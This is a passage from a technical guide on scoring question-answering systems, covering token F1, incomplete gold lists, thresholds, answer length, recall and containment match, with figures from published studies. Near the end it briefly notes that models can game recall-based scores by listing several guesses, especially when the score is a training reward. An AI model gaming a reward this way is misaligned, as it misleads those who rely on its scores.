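recall = matched items / items on the gold list

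F1 = 2 × matched items / (items in the model answer + items on the gold list)

Answer-level F1 and token F1 can differ substantially. For example, a model answers "New York, New Mexico" when asked which states the Holland Tunnel connects, and the gold items are "New York" and "New Jersey". One of the two items matches, so answer-level F1 is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. Token F1 on the whole string is 2 × 3/8 = 0.75, because the "New" in "New Mexico" also matches the "New" in "New Jersey".

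A missing gold item does a different kind of harm here than a missing alias. Take the question of which countries border Switzerland. The correct answer has five items: Germany, France, Italy, Austria and Liechtenstein. If the gold list lacks Liechtenstein, three model answers score as follows:

| Model answer | F1 with the incomplete list | F1 with the full list |
|---|---|---|
| All five countries | 0.89 | 1.00 |
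| Four countries, without Liechtenstein | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| The same four and Spain | 0.89 | 0.80 |

With the incomplete list, the complete answer has a recall of 4/4 but a precision of only 4/5. It scores below an answer that leaves out a country and level with one that makes up a neighbour. In general, if the gold list has n items and lacks k others, a model that names all n + k gets

F1 = 2n / (2n + k)

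One missing item lowers the score by 0.33 when the list has a single item, 0.11 when it has four and 0.05 when it has ten. Adding an alias can only raise scores under the best-answer rule, but adding an item lowers the recall of every system that didn't name it, so a dataset of this kind has to record which entries are separate items and which are other names for the same item.

Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025), in *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, repaired the answer lists of QUEST-LOFT, which has 100 test questions whose answers are sets of films and books. The original QUEST project generated the questions and answers automatically from Wikipedia categories, and human raters then vetted them. In the version Scales and colleagues used, all answers come from 328 films and books with fixed titles, so a program can compare the sets directly without having to match different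 names for the same item.

They pooled the original gold answers with the answers of every system they tested and looked up the evidence for each. Answers that clearly fitted the question went on the revised list. Debatable answers no longer counted for or against a system, and the rest counted as wrong. Some answers that had looked like model mistakes were correct but missing from the original list. They also removed 26 gold answers, across 21 questions, as clearly wrong. One of these was "Undercover with the KKK", which had been listed as a film about ideologies set in outer space.

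The study that introduced QUEST-LOFT mainly reported a score that gives credit for a question only if the model names every gold item. This score rose from 0.28 to 0.50 for a model that receives all the documents at once, and from 0.35 to 0.55 for one that receives only the 40 most relevant. Scales and colleagues conclude that the gold answer was wrong or debatable in at least a third of the original errors.

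The two comparisons give just under a third (0.22 of 0.72 and 0.20 of 0.65), but only if the revised list accounts for the whole rise. Scales and colleagues had also rebuilt the systems and merged passages from the same Wikipedia page, which made the task easier. Any rise due to the revised list must come from the items they removed, because adding items makes a list harder to name in full. Twelve questions now have no clearly correct answer, and any response to them gets full credit if the code applies the rule literally. The figures are therefore good evidence that the old list contained errors, but they don't measure how much it had left out.

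In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) tried to get the answer lists right from the start. Annotators wrote 9,045 questions from Wikipedia tables, each answered by a list, and added dates where needed so that the answer wouldn't change. A second annotator checked every question against its table. Of about 10,000 draft questions, 532 had items missing from their answer lists. In a later audit of 481 finished questions, 1.7% contained an error.

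Because the items are free text, the scoring code first pairs each item in the model answer with at most one gold item, choosing the pairs that maximize total word overlap. A model judge then decides whether each pair matches, and unpaired items count as wrong. For example, on a question about which films won the Silwerskerm Award for Best Feature Film between 2017 and 2022, the model named three of the four winners and one film that had only been nominated, so precision, recall and F1 are all 3/4.

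To test this method, people graded 3,313 items from three models' answers. They agreed with the model judge on 92.8% of the items, and F1 scores based on their grades correlated at 0.965 with those based on the judge's. But the graders followed the same rules as the judge and compared each item with the gold list. The agreement shows that the judge applies the list much as people do, and it would be just as high if the list lacked correct items.

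Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran acknowledge that they checked completeness only against the source table. If the table leaves out a film that qualifies, a model that names the film gets a lower precision score. They publish the source page with every question so that others can find and correct such gaps.

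## Which correct answers does token F1 credit, and which wrong ones?

Completing a gold answer list takes people and time. Token F1 looks like a cheaper remedy, because an answer can get some credit without being on the list. But a correct answer may share most of its words with the gold answer or none, and so may a wrong one. EM is 0 for all three of these answers:

| Question | Gold answer | Model answer | Correct? | Token F1 |
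|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did the US flag get its 50th star? | July 4, 1960 | 1960 | yes | 0.50 |
| What was Beijing previously known as? | Peking | Jicheng | yes | 0 |
| When did the US flag get its 50th star? | July 4, 1960 | July 4, 1961 | no | 0.67 |

The two correct answers, "1960" and "Jicheng", are examples from Kamalloo and colleagues, and the wrong date, "July 4, 1961", is made up for comparison. Token F1 gives "1960" half a point, while EM gives it none. Both give "Jicheng" zero, because this older name for the city shares no word with "Peking". Token F1 also gives "July 4, 1961" two thirds of a point, while EM correctly gives it none.

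### When a wrong answer outscores a correct one

The wrong date also scores higher than the correct year. After normalisation the gold answer has three words. "1960" shares one of them, so its F1 is 2 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.50. "July 4, 1961" shares two, for an F1 of 2 × 2 / (3 + 3) = 0.67.

This isn't a quirk of dates. Take a gold answer of n different words. A wrong answer that replaces one of them with another word gets

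F1 = (n − 1) / n

A correct answer that keeps k of the n words and adds none gets

F1 = 2k / (n + k)

The correct answer scores higher than the answer with one wrong word only if it leaves out at most one word of the gold answer. If it leaves out two or more, it scores lower, however long the gold answer is.

One wrong word often makes a short answer wrong, but token F1 still credits the words that match. Bulian and colleagues give an example from SQuAD, where the question is what people commonly believe about the relationship between NP and co-NP, two classes of computational problems. The gold answer is "NP is not equal to co-NP", and the model answered "P is not equal to NP", which is a different conjecture. Each answer has six words and they share five, so F1 is 10/12, or 0.83 (the paper prints 0.84). F1 ignores word order, so "NP" counts as a match even though it comes first in the gold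 answer and last in the model's.

Newer systems produce the same kind of error. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) compared F1 with judgments by Google's Gemini Flash model on 1,176 question-answer pairs and found errors in both directions. "June 3, 1943" scored 0.67 as a composer's date of birth, although the composer was born on 2 June. In a physics question, the gold answer was 2ℤ, the even integers, and the model answered ℤ₂, a group with only two elements. The two answers contain the same symbols and F1 ignores their order, so the wrong answer scored 1.

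### What human raters accept

Examples like these don't show how common such errors are. Measuring that requires many human judgments of answers that aren't on the gold list, which Bulian and colleagues collected for SQuAD.

They first defined a model answer as equivalent to a gold answer if it contains at least the same relevant information and adds nothing misleading and no excessive superfluous detail. This definition is asymmetric. For example, one question asks what is typical of Southern California's weather apart from many sunny days. The gold answer is "infrequent rain", and the model answer "rain" fails because it drops the important word. If the gold answer were "rain" and the model answer "infrequent rain", the model would have added something useful. Token F1 is 0.67 in both cases because swapping the two answers doesn't change the result of the formula.

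An answer can be better than the gold answer and still score badly. When asked why Warsaw has so many plant species, a model answered with the city's location "within the border region of several big floral regions". The gold answer was just "location". The model's answer gets an F1 of 0.14, or 0.17 if the scoring code deletes "the".

Bulian and colleagues took answers from several extractive systems and removed every answer that matched a gold answer exactly. Raters saw the question, the Wikipedia passage, a gold answer and the model answer. They first said whether the model answer was completely different from the gold answer. If it wasn't, they said whether it would tell the person asking at least as much, without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous. The model answer counted as equivalent only if it passed both tests. This gave 23,260 ratings. When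 several people rated the same pair of answers, they all agreed over 88% of the time.

The raters called 55% of the pairs equivalent. The share was 70% for questions from SQuAD's training set, which leaves about 45% for questions from the development set. One likely reason for the gap is that training questions have a single gold answer, while development questions usually have three. With a single gold answer, EM rejects more answers that differ from it only trivially.

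Under this definition, an answer is equivalent if it can replace a listed one, so a correct answer that states a different fact is not equivalent. This matters little on SQuAD, where the passage usually determines the answer. But the Jeep question has two unrelated correct answers, so we can't use the ratings to judge how F1 treats it.

### How well token F1 agrees with the raters

To compare F1 with a yes-or-no rating, one has to choose a cut and count every answer that reaches it as equivalent. Bulian and colleagues tried a cut of 0.5 and a cut tuned to give the best agreement on the training examples, which came out at 0.2. On 9,724 test ratings, the verdicts agreed with the raters as follows:

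| Method | Agreement with raters, % |
|---|---|
| EM | 54.7 |
| Token F1, cut at 0.5 | 76.0 |
| Token F1, tuned cut | 82.9 |
| BEM | 89.7 |

EM's figure is the share of pairs rated "not equivalent", because every pair in the test had already failed EM. Token F1 did much better. With the tuned cut, it also beat BERTScore (70.9%), which compares words by their representations in the language model BERT, and narrowly beat LERC (80.7%), an existing model trained to rate answers.

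For BEM, short for BERT matching, Bulian and colleagues trained BERT on the 9,090 rated pairs from the training set to predict whether a rater would accept an answer. BEM takes as input the question and both answers, but not the passage. In a comparison on one system's answers, adding the passage made it slightly worse, and leaving out the question as well made it slightly worse again. A symmetrised version, which gives the same result whichever answer comes first, matched only 84.6% of the test ratings. So about five points of BEM's accuracy come from information about which answer is the gold one, which F1 can't use.

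Bulian and colleagues built sets of candidate answers to show to a user, making them large enough that 90% would include a correct answer. The sets have to be larger when the scoring method misses more of the correct answers in the calibration data. They averaged 11.3 candidates when only SQuAD's listed answers counted as correct, 6.9 when answers were accepted by token F1, and 4.3 with either human ratings or BEM.

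BEM was trained on short extracted answers, and Bulian and colleagues warn that it tends to accept extra detail from a generative model even when that detail may be invented. Kamalloo and colleagues later found that BEM accepted 18 answers from zero-shot InstructGPT that contained unsupported claims and that people had rejected. It still rejected 217 of the 493 correct answers that EM had missed. However, BEM's ranking of their 12 systems was much closer to the human ranking than F1's was (Kendall's tau was 0.70 against 0.37).

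### Why an F1 of 0.6 does not mean 60% correct

*ENGRAM* (2025), a paper on giving conversational systems a memory, includes the example statements "Fiona was born in March" and "Fiona is born in February". Both have five words, and they share "Fiona", "born" and "in", so F1 is 2 × 3/10, or 0.6. If the first is the gold answer, the second gets the month wrong, which is the only thing the question could be asking about. The correct answer "Fiona's birth was in March" also shares three of its five words with the gold answer, so it scores 0.6 too. The bare answer "March" is also correct but scores 0.33.

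So an F1 of 0.6 does not mean that 60% of the answer is true. Bulian and colleagues speak of a "false impression of graduality", and two of their answer pairs illustrate it. Both pairs have an F1 of 0.8, because one answer has two words and the other has the same two plus one more. For a question about which types of teachers are retiring, "secondary school" is as good as "secondary school teachers", since the question already mentions teachers. But raters did not accept "O notation" and "Big O notation" as equivalent.

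Partial credit would make sense if an answer had several parts and the model got some of them right. Naming two of three founders, for example, arguably earns part of a point. But when the question asks for a single fact, the answer is either right or wrong, and an F1 between 0 and 1 doesn't show which.

### Turning F1 into a verdict

Using a cut in the final evaluation too avoids fractional scores. Each answer then counts as 1 or 0, and the average is the share of answers that reach the cut. This thresholded F1 can differ widely from mean F1. Suppose one system gets six of ten answers exactly right and the other four share no word with a gold answer, while a second system gets an F1 of 0.6 on all ten. Both have a mean F1 of 0.6. The first system scores 60% with a cut at either 0.5 or 0.7, while the second scores 100% at 0.5 and 0% at 0.7.

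The result therefore depends on the threshold, and lying in the middle of the range doesn't make 0.5 a natural choice. "Tim Cook" has an F1 of 0.4 against "Timothy Donald Cook", so a threshold of 0.5 rejects it and a threshold of 0.3 accepts it. In Bulian and colleagues' data, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 raised agreement by seven points. Only the verdicts on pairs scoring between those values changed, so most of those pairs must have been equivalent.

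A cut at 0.2 is very easy for short answers to meet. One shared word is enough if the two answers total no more than ten words. Yet meeting the cut was a fairly good sign of equivalence on SQuAD. Raters judged 45.3% of the test pairs "equivalent", and classifying pairs by the tuned cut gave a different result from the raters' on 17.1%. In the worst case, where all of those 17.1% were non-equivalent answers that met the cut, 45.3 / (45.3 + 17.1), or about 73%, of the accepted pairs were still equivalent. Completely different answers were mostly easy to exclude because they shared no word with the gold answer.

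A low threshold works there because the system copies from the same passage as the annotators, so its answer usually overlaps with the gold answer if it finds the right place and uses quite different words if it doesn't. A generative system can produce the right sentence with the wrong year, and no threshold fixes this, because any that accepts the correct "1960" at 0.50 also accepts the wrong "July 4, 1961" at 0.67.

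Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that ROUGE-F1, the word-overlap score they tried on lists before turning to a model judge, can credit wrong items and miss correct ones. It pairs two items only if their overlap is at least 0.5. An item with the year 2002 instead of 2000 can pass if the words around it match, while an item with a paraphrase such as "title game" for "championship game" may go unpaired.

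Thresholded overlap scores are common in research on whether a model's confidence predicts its accuracy, because that research needs a right-or-wrong label for every answer. *MCQA-Eval* (2025) notes that earlier work set the threshold by hand, at 0.7 in one case, and that another value could change the results. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) compared labels from thresholded ROUGE-L, a different overlap score from token F1, with human annotators' labels on 450 answers. Agreement between the F1 version of ROUGE-L and the annotators depended heavily on the threshold, and a badly chosen one gave nearly every answer the same label. Anyone who reports thresholded token F1 should therefore state the threshold and show that the resulting labels agree with human judgments on the same kind of answer.

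### Why mean F1 can still come close to accuracy

The case for token F1 rests mainly on average scores. Bulian and colleagues scored three extractive systems on the whole SQuAD development set: BiDAF, an early system, and XLNet and Luke, which were near the top of the leaderboard in 2022. They also calculated each system's accuracy from the human ratings, counting an answer as correct if it matched a gold answer or was equivalent to one. The last column gives mean F1 with only one gold answer per question instead of about three.

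| System | EM | Mean F1 | Human ratings | Mean F1, one gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.6 | 80.8 | 83.3 | 73.3 |
| XLNet | 88.6 | 94.2 | 96.7 | 86.6 |
| Luke | 89.8 | 95.0 | 96.8 | 87.3 |

With the full list of gold answers, EM underestimates accuracy by 7 to 12 points and mean F1 by only about 2. F1 is therefore the better single estimate of accuracy for a system that extracts short answers.

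It gets there partly because its errors offset each other. With A for accuracy, c for the average F1 of correct answers and w for the average F1 of wrong ones, as before, the error of mean F1 is

mean F1 − A = (1 − A) × w − A × (1 − c)

The first term is the credit that wrong answers receive, and the second is the credit that correct answers lose. If the two are equal, mean F1 equals accuracy, even though F1 may have scored many individual answers badly.

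The other reason is that most answers had already passed EM. BiDAF failed EM on 28.4% of the questions. The figures in the table imply that these failed answers had an average F1 of 0.32, while the raters accepted 41% of them. Luke failed on 10.2%, with an average F1 of 0.51 and an acceptance rate of 68%. Token F1 was thus well below the raters' acceptance rate on the answers that failed EM, which are the only ones where it can differ from EM, but there were few of them. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, by contrast, zero-shot InstructGPT failed EM on 87% of the questions, and partial credit closed only about a quarter of the gap between its EM and its accuracy by human judgement.

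The single-answer column is the most direct test of whether partial credit can replace missing gold answers. Removing the additional answers lowered each system's F1 by about 7.5 points. For XLNet and Luke, F1 with one gold answer is lower than EM with the full list, so the extra gold answers raised scores more than partial credit did. BEM scores fell by only about 4 points. This is also an easy test for F1, because the missing answers are mostly other versions of the same span and tend to share words with the one that remains.

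All three systems lost nearly the same amount, so their order didn't change. Luke and XLNet were only 0.1 points apart in the human ratings, but Luke led by 1.2 points on EM and 0.8 on F1.

### When right and wrong answers look alike

SQuAD is a favourable case for token F1. In *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation*, Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019) regard F1 as reasonable for many datasets with extracted answers, but they also tested it on ROPES, where they expected trouble. ROPES contains questions about cause and effect, many of which offer two options, such as "tip A or tip B". For one question, the gold answer is "tip B", and the wrong answer "tip A" scores 0.66. Sharing one word of two would normally give 0.5, but normalisation deletes the "A" as an article, which leaves only "tip" and raises the score to two thirds.

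A system that picked between two such options by tossing a coin would have an EM of 50 and a mean F1 of about 83, because it would get an F1 of 1 for each correct answer and 0.67 for each wrong one. The partial credit comes from words that both options share, which the system could copy from the question.

Chen and colleagues took 500 ROPES answers that had failed EM and rated them from 1 to 5 by how well they captured the information in the gold answer. About 400 got the lowest rating. The rank correlation between F1 and the ratings was 0.59, the highest of the four measures they tried on ROPES and ahead of 0.45 for BERTScore, but F1 still gave many wrong answers high scores. EM gave all 500 answers a score of 0, which was correct for most of them.

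For freely written answers, Chen and colleagues used two other datasets and measured overlap scores related to F1, but not F1 itself. NarrativeQA contains questions about the plots of books and films. The second dataset, from the 2018 SemEval competition, has questions about everyday situations. These were originally multiple-choice, but the researchers had a model write its own answers. The correlation with human ratings fell from 0.71 on NarrativeQA to 0.57 on SemEval for ROUGE-L, and from 0.62 to 0.44 for BLEU-1, which counts single shared words. For METEOR, which also accepts synonyms and words with the same stem, it fell from 0.75 to 0.64.

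Token F1 would probably have fallen too, since it also relies on exact word matches. One SemEval question asks why someone threw away the old batteries, and the gold answer is "They were no longer useful". A model might answer correctly with "They were dead" or incorrectly with "They were expensive". Each shares only "they were" with the gold answer and gets an F1 of 0.5. Even in NarrativeQA, where overlap scores did better, a correct answer can share no words with the gold answers. The question "Who comes to pick up the package the next day?" has the gold answers "drug dealers" and "the drug dealer". The model answered "two men", which is how the passage introduces them. The human rating for this answer was 5 out of 5, but its token F1 is 0.

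*Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) reports token F1 on freely written answers to questions from the LoCoMo dataset. It compared six systems that store and look up past conversations. AMem, which tends to answer in its own words, came fifth with a mean F1 of 0.116, while a model judge placed it fourth. SimpleMem's F1 was more than twice as high, at 0.268, although the judge scored it below 0.30. A change of one place among six systems is weak evidence that F1 ranked them wrongly. But the F1 gap between AMem and SimpleMem is a poor guide to how many more questions SimpleMem answered correctly, or even whether it answered more.

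## How does the length of an answer change its F1?

Memory systems such as AMem and SimpleMem can differ in token F1 just because one writes longer answers. Extra words lower F1 even when the answer contains every gold word and everything it adds is true.

Suppose the gold answer has g words and the model answer has n words, including all g gold words. Precision is then g/n and recall is 1, so

F1 = 2g / (n + g)

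Dividing the top and bottom by g shows that only the ratio of the two lengths matters:

F1 = 2 / (n/g + 1)

A correct answer gets 0.67 if it is twice as long as the gold answer, 0.5 if it is three times as long and 0.2 if it is nine times as long. For gold answers of one and three words, the formula gives:

| Words in the model answer | F1, one-word gold answer | F1, three-word gold answer |
|---|---|---|
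| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Extra words lower F1 most when the gold answer is a single word, because they make up a larger share of the generated answer. Adding four words to a correct answer lowers F1 to 0.33 if the gold answer has one word, but only to 0.60 if it has three.

Many datasets have gold answers this short. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha et al., 2023) reports an average gold answer length of 2.16 words for Natural Questions and 2.46 for HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. The average is 10.98 for TopiOCQA, whose questions are asked in conversation. Against a gold answer of average length, a correct 20-word answer would get an F1 of about 0.2 in Natural Questions or HotpotQA and about 0.7 in TopiOCQA.

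Ho, Boudin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, give an example in which the question asks which agency a certain lawyer came to run. The gold answer is "EPA", and the model answered "Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)". One of its four words matches, so F1 is 2 × 1 / (4 + 1) = 0.4. "EPA" alone would have scored 1, although many readers would find the longer answer more helpful. (The full name without the abbreviation would have scored 0, but that is the fault of a missing alias, not of length.)

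Answer length can affect F1 enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose one system answers 50% of the questions correctly, using exactly the gold words. Another answers 90% correctly, but its correct answers contain all the gold words and are three times as long as the gold answers. If wrong answers share no words with the gold answers, the mean F1 is 50 for the first system and 45 for the second.

### One model, three prompts

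Chen and colleagues measured the effect of wording in their 2026 comparison of memory systems. They gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, the full conversations from LoCoMo, so that no memory system was involved, and changed only the prompt that asks for the answer:

| Answering prompt | Token F1 |
|---|---|
| From the SimpleMem paper | 18.7 |
| From the LoCoMo paper | 36.1 |
| Asking for a terse answer | 52.9 |

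They attribute the whole 34-point difference to verbosity, which the formula makes plausible. If the terse answers were as long as the gold answers, verbose answers between four and five times that length would be enough to explain the drop from 52.9 to 18.7. But a prompt can also change which questions the model gets right, and F1 alone can't separate this from the effect of length.

Either way, the prompt made more difference than many memory systems do. When Chen and colleagues scored ten set-ups on LoCoMo with a model judge, the best and worst were 21.5 points apart. The F1 gap between SimpleMem and AMem in the earlier example was about 15 points. If a paper copies a competitor's F1 from an older publication but runs its own system with a terser prompt, the apparent gain may come entirely from the prompt. Anyone comparing published scores should therefore check the answering prompts first,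 and preferably rerun the older system with the new prompt.

Models given the same prompt can still write answers of different lengths. Ho and colleagues gave eight models the same instructions and noticed that some wrote complete sentences or repeated part of the question. On HotpotQA, Mixtral 8x7B had a lower F1 than the smaller Mistral 7B (26.1 against 32.2), although the study's best model judge rated Mixtral higher (84.6 against 75.5). Differences in style could explain this reversal, but the researchers didn't test that for these two models.

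### When overlap scores supply the labels

Length also causes problems when researchers label answers correct or wrong by thresholding an overlap score, then use those labels to test uncertainty estimates or hallucination detectors. An uncertainty estimate is a number for how unsure a model is of its answer, and a hallucination detector flags answers that are probably false. The usual measure for both is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect estimate gives 1.

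Much of the evidence here concerns ROUGE-L, not token F1. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both answers in the same order, with or without other words in between (the longest common subsequence), and computes precision, recall and F1 from its length. If the model answer contains the whole gold answer, that series is the gold answer, and ROUGE-L F1 is again 2g / (n + g), apart from differences in normalisation. Answer length therefore affects both scores in the same way, although they treat word order differently.

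With a cut at t, an answer that contains the gold answer counts as correct only if

n ≤ g × (2/t − 1)

At an F1 cutoff of 0.3, which several studies use, an answer that contains the whole gold answer can be at most 5.67 times as long as it. If the gold answer is one word, the limit is five words. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of hallucination detectors, gives the example "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813". The gold answer is "1813", so this 12-word answer has an F1 of 2/13, or 0.15, and counts as a hallucination.

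A made-up case shows how this can make a useless uncertainty estimate look good. Suppose a model gives 50 short and 50 long answers, and 30 of each are correct. Length is then unrelated to correctness, and using it as an uncertainty estimate gives an AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the cutoff labels every long answer as wrong but labels the short ones accurately. Only the 30 correct short answers are labelled correct, and the other 70 answers, 50 of them long, are labelled wrong. The AUROC for length rises to 0.86 (counting ties as half), although length still doesn't help find wrong answers.

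Random labelling errors do less harm. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* works out what happens if the errors have nothing to do with the uncertainty estimate. Let p be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and q the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. The paper's formula then simplifies to

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (p + q − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

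If p and q are both 0.9, true values of 0.80 and 0.70 are estimated as 0.74 and 0.66. The distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor for every estimate, so the better one still scores higher.

This no longer holds if the same thing affects both the labelling errors and the estimate, as length often does. For example, a common uncertainty estimate uses the probability the model assigns to its whole answer. This is the product of the token probabilities, each at most 1, so longer answers tend to look less certain. An overlap score with a cutoff also rejects longer answers more often, and the estimate is credited with predicting these rejections.

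The study tested eight uncertainty estimates on four datasets and four models of about 7 billion parameters. It labelled answers in seven ways, one of which was token F1 with a threshold of 0.3. The ranking of the estimates depended on the labelling method. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer was competitive with established estimates when the labels came from overlap scores or from similarity between learned text representations, but ranked last when they came from a model judge. The prompt had asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", so most answers were bound to be longer than the gold answers. The effect of length should be smaller for models that answer in a word or two.

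*The Illusion of Progress* asked two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer "as briefly as possible". It then tested several hallucination detectors, once with labels from ROUGE-L cut at 0.3 and once with labels from a model judge, GPT-4o-mini. For Mistral on Natural Questions, with no sample answers in the prompt, the AUROC values included:

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
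| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Effective rank (how varied the model's internal representations are) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore (how consistent they are across several answers) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the answer's words are to the model) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy (how much several answers differ in meaning) | 0.836 | 0.729 |

With ROUGE-L labels, length alone beat every detector in the table. Semantic entropy ranked last with those labels but first with judge labels. The paper reports a 45.9% drop for perplexity, but this figure divides the difference by the lower value. Relative to the original 0.852, the drop is about 31%.

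Length still has an AUROC above 0.5 with judge labels because Mistral's wrong answers did tend to be longer, so part of the length-based detectors' performance is real. The gap in AUROC between ROUGE-L and judge labels also varied a great deal. For Llama with five sample answers in the prompt, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.78 with either kind of label. The paper's check against human raters doesn't show how often ROUGE-L is wrong in general, because its 200 answers came from cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed.

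A further experiment repeated sentences in Mistral's answers to make them longer without adding information. Four repetitions raised the AUROC measured with ROUGE-L labels on Natural Questions from 0.852 to 0.964.

### Getting a shorter answer to score

The easiest remedy is to ask for a short answer. This worked for GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, but Mistral largely failed to follow the instruction to be brief. Mistral's accuracy on Natural Questions was 7.8% according to ROUGE-L labels and 39.0% according to the judge. Adding five questions with short sample answers to the prompt raised the ROUGE-L figure to 20.9%, while the judge's figure fell slightly, to 35.8%.

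Sample answers in a prompt can change more than the format of a model's answers. With the same five examples, Llama refused to answer 692 of the 3,610 questions, up from 139. Its accuracy fell from 43.2% to 29.2% according to the judge but rose from 24.2% to 28.1% according to ROUGE-L. Someone who saw only the ROUGE-L scores would have thought the new prompt was better.

The other way to get a short answer is to let the model write freely and extract the final answer afterwards. A label such as "Answer:" is enough if the model uses it reliably. Otherwise a second model can extract the answer. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) study how language models respond when the text they receive contradicts what they learned in training. They pass every answer that has more than four words or contains a list through an extractor, then compare the result strictly with the gold name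 and its aliases from the Wikidata database. They use the same extractor for every method they compare and never show it the gold answer. An extractor given the gold answer could pick it out of a list of guesses, and the system would get credit for a choice it didn't make.

Extraction adds a second model to the scoring, and that model can make mistakes. If it picks the wrong name from a correct sentence, the system being scored loses the point. Researchers therefore need to check a sample of extractions by hand, especially if some systems write much longer answers than others. Extraction also doesn't help when a correct answer uses an alias that is missing from the gold list.

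### Token recall

Another option is to score only token recall, which does not penalise extra words. Breck and colleagues did this in 1999 for answers of roughly equal length.

Extra words in an answer lower its precision, and therefore its F1, even when the answer contains every word of the gold answer. For example, "Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)" has a recall of 1 against the gold answer "EPA", but three of its four words count against precision. Adlakha and colleagues give the example of the question "Where are One Direction from?", whose gold answer is "London, England". The model's reply begins "One Direction are from London, England", and those words alone have an F1 of 0.5. The full reply also mentions Mullingar in Ireland, and its F1 is 0.36. Recall is 1 in both cases.

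To compare the scores with human judgement, Adlakha and colleagues collected 1,200 responses from four language models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, to questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TopiOCQA. Annotators judged 961 of them correct, or 80%. The averages in the last column follow from the other two:

| Score | Mean for correct responses | Mean for wrong responses | Mean for all responses |
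|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Token F1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Token recall | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.73 |

Token F1 was 0.3 or lower for 448 of the 961 correct responses, most often because the response was more elaborate than the gold answer. Mean recall was 7 points below the human accuracy, while mean F1 was 42 points below.

However, wrong responses also score more than twice as high on recall as on F1. This mattered little here because wrong responses were rare, as the study had selected questions for which the model received the passage with the answer. If only 30% of responses were correct, and the average scores for correct and wrong responses stayed the same, mean recall would be 0.42 and mean F1 0.21. Recall would then overstate accuracy by 12 points, and F1 would understate it by 9.

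An answer can also gain recall from words that match the gold answer by chance. "The new bridge is in York" has a recall of 1 against the gold answer "New York" because it contains both gold words. Such matches are more likely in longer answers.

### Containment match

Containment match avoids this error by requiring the gold answer to appear as an unbroken string. The bridge in York gets 0, and "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" gets 1 against "1995".

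The result depends on how the matching is implemented. If the code compares raw strings, the gold answer "Iran" matches the model answer "Tirana". *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) therefore counts only complete words and phrases, and keeps the raw comparison only for continuity with its earlier results. Some code also accepts a model answer that appears inside the gold answer. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) notes that gold answers sometimes begin with a preposition that correct responses omit. Matching "1887" with "in 1887" requires this reverse check, but the same rule would accept "rain" for "infrequent rain".

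*A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026), which tests long answers for staff at a scientific facility, reports a containment score under the name "EM". A reader who compares this score with an ordinary EM would wrongly conclude that the system phrases its answers just like the gold list.

How often the additional credit is deserved depends on the questions. In *SearchHorizonBench* (2026), a test of search by AI agents, an audit included 15 answers that passed containment match but failed EM. Two panels of AI reviewers each confirmed ten and left five unresolved. The sample is small, but it suggests that most of the additional credit was deserved on this test.

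*MemLens* (2026), a benchmark for models that have to remember long histories of text and images, found containment match unsuitable as its main score. Its answers include counts, dates, amounts of money and rankings, which a model can write in several ways. Models also often included several sentences of reasoning with the answer, so if the gold answer is "3", any unrelated 3 in the reasoning counts as a match.

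### Lists of guesses and negations

Recall and containment match ignore whatever else the answer says, so a system can raise both by naming more candidates. Take the question "What is the capital of France?" with the gold answer "Paris":

| Model answer | Acceptable? | EM | Token F1 | Recall and containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| The capital of France is Paris | yes | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
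| Lyon, Marseille or Paris | no | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Lyon, not Paris | no | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

A list of k one-word guesses that includes the gold answer always has a recall of 1, but its F1 is 2 / (k + 1). The precision term is therefore useful because it penalizes long lists. But it also penalizes the extra words in a full sentence, and in this table both unacceptable answers rank above the correct sentence.

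*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* points out that models can exploit the recall version of ROUGE-L in the same way, by giving several wrong answers alongside the correct one. The incentive to do so is stronger when the score is a training reward.

A length limit reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *MemLens* gives 0 to any response of more than 500 words, which stops extremely long outputs but still allows dozens of guesses. A tighter limit rejects more lists of guesses but also more correct explanations.

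Negation needs a different check, because an answer can be short, name only two candidates and still reject the right one. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), a study of how models react when a user disputes their answers, uses containment match as its main score. It gives the example "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", which containment match accepts when Hopper is the gold answer. To find such cases, Tran used a language model to read the long answers from one of the tested models in full, and searched the other models' answers for negations with a regular expression. A regular expression search takes little compute, but it can only flag answers for review, since a rule that rejected every answer containing "not" would also reject "Paris, not Lyon" when Paris is the gold answer.

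## When is exact match the better choice?

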